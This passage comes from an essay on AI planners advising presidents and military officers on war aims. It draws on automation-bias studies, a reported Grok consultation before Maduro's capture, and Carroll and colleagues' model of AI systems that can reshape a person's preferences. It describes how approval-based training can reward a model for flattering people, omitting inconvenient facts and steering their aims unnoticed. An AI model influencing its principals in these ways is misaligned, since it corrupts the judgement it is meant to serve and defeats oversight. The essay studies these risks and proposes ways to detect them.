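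There is less evidence on officials, and it is more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments, one of them with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This was soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, so the participants may have been unusually wary. Officials could still be influenced by an AI's advice, because the result suggests that they treat a machine like any other adviser, and Jost and colleagues' study of presidential meetings found that advisers probably do influence presidents. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system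 or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much. However, that experiment tested beliefs about a fact, and the participants were members of the public.

According to Tomazin (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, TIME magazine reported that Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during a meeting in December 2025. He asked how Venezuelans might react if he captured their leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok predicted that many would welcome it. American forces seized Maduro the next month, and crowds celebrated in the streets.

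The headline goes further than the evidence. InternetUA's *Трамп консультувався з Grok перед операцією із захоплення Мадуро* (2026) notes that the account comes from an official who was at the meeting, that there is no public transcript, and that nothing published shows Grok's answer decided the matter. Trump had already ordered strikes on Venezuelan boats, and he asked Grok for a prediction about capturing Maduro, an idea he already had. An encouraging answer may have made him more confident, but on this account the aim did not come from the chatbot. The episode is better evidence that a president will consult such a system informally, with no staff procedure to check how he phrases the question. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers questioned this reliance on a privately controlled chatbot and warned that its answers could be inaccurate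 or manipulated.

### When the learner can change the aim

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's goal as fixed, and the machine must discover it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens without that assumption. They add a variable, *θ*, to the usual states and actions. It represents the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> depends on it. Each action by the AI can change *θ* as well as the outside world, so the AI can change how the person judges its actions.

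Carroll and colleagues' main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate this now, but he would be glad of it once converted. No course of action is best by both his current and his later standards, and they call such cases "normatively ambiguous".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner advises the president once a month for four months. Each month it recommends either peace talks, which would go on without its advice, or a campaign for the enemy's capital. Under her original aims, a month of talks is worth 1 to her and a month of campaigning −4. After one month of campaigning she adopts the larger aim, and from then on a month of campaigning is worth 5 and a month of talks −2. If the planner recommends talks throughout, the total is 4. If it recommends the campaign throughout, the total depends on which of her aims are used. It is −16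 by her original aims, −4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 11 by the aims she holds during each month, and 20 by her final aims.

The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare to this example.

| Values that count | Advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she holds each month | Campaign | Rewards changing her mind if that makes her easier to satisfy |
| Her final ones | Campaign | Ignores every objection she had along the way |
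| Her original ones | Talks | Stops her from learning, and may lock in a mistake |
| Those she would have had without the planner | Talks | Gives up on helping her improve them |
| Those she holds each month, if the planner never changes them | Talks | May leave the planner able to do almost nothing |
| Those she holds this month, ignoring the future | Talks | Can still influence her, and plans badly |
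| One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| All versions, each of which must do at least as well as without the planner | Talks | Often permits only inaction |

The better choice also depends on the planner's time horizon. If each month is judged by the aims she holds in that month, campaigning is worth 5*n* − 9 over *n* months and talking is worth *n*, so campaigning is worse over two months and better from three months onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases with two possible reward functions, a long enough horizon makes influence worthwhile whenever it leads to higher average rewards. A short horizon does not reliably protect against harmful influence, because some kinds, such as misleading headlines, bring rewards immediately and do their damage later.

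The objectives that recommend talks are not necessarily the safe ones, because the same numbers can describe a different situation. Suppose the war is already under way and will continue without the planner, and the alternative is to negotiate. The president hates the first month of negotiation, then comes to see the war as a mistake and is glad to be ending it. Now the objectives that protect her original aims keep her fighting, while those that reward changing her mind bring peace. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is legitimate. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs defended the aim of March 1964 against McNaughton's smaller one, and a planner that protected the original aim would have recommended the same.

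Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots already resembles the rule that counts final values, because people rate an answer after they have read it. Such training can reward a model for winning approval by flattering people or leaving out inconvenient information. A planner built on one of these models might do the same in a meeting about war aims. The machine in an assistance game, which is unsure of the goal and therefore asks, would have the same problem if its questions changed the answer.

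### Finding aims or supplying them

One view is that a questioning system helps leaders discover what they want. A president always hears her options from advisers, who are seldom neutral. McNamara, for example, plainly favoured one of the three courses in his paper of July 1965. Carroll's comparison with what would happen without the machine should therefore use a president advised by a real staff as its baseline, not a president deciding alone. A system could write the case for each of McNamara's three courses at equal length, describe every settlement in two ways, and ask about refugees when her staff had forgotten them. It would do this without fatigue or career ambitions. If she had an underlying preference, or at least a few lasting priorities, this process should reveal them better than a single memorandum would.

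The opposing view is that the system gives the leader the aim it then appears to discover. People in the writing experiments generally did not notice that a machine had changed their opinions, so a president's sincere agreement with a summary of her aims would be weak evidence that she had held them beforehand. The influence could also be much more uniform than that of human advisers. Johnson heard Ball and McNamara disagree, but if every department prepared its papers with the same model, the papers might share a slant that no one in the room could see. Several commands already expect to use agents from a single contractor.

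The experiments support the second view more directly, since they randomly assigned people to slanted systems and measured the change. Support for the first view is mostly indirect, because greater consistency after questioning fits both views. But no experiment has tested an adviser that follows Payne, Bettman and Schkade's code on experienced officials with days to think, so the comparison is between slanted systems and a well-designed one that hardly exists.

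A wargame could help show whether AI planners uncover officers' aims or supply them. Teams of officers would face the same crisis, each with a planner that opened with different options, wording and numbers and then questioned the team at length. If the teams ended with similar aims, the questioning probably uncovered something they shared. If their aims still reflected the planners' opening proposals, the planners would have supplied them. The planners would need different underlying models, because a single model could lead every team to the same aims. I expect the teams would converge on national survival, but much less on what to demand in a distant war.

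No such test could show whether a particular president had found her own aim. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026), who studies AI and its governance, was asked how anyone could tell whether a president using an AI assistant was still in control or merely endorsing its conclusion. Bryson replied that there is no simple way to monitor this, and that powerful decision-makers need a network of people who hold them to account.

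Those people would need something to compare the final aim with. The president could write down what she wants from a war, and what she wants to keep, before she or her staff consult the planner. The note would be rough and perhaps wrong, but a later reader could see which aims appeared only after the planner had offered its options. However, Vego observes that leaders avoid writing this kind of note.
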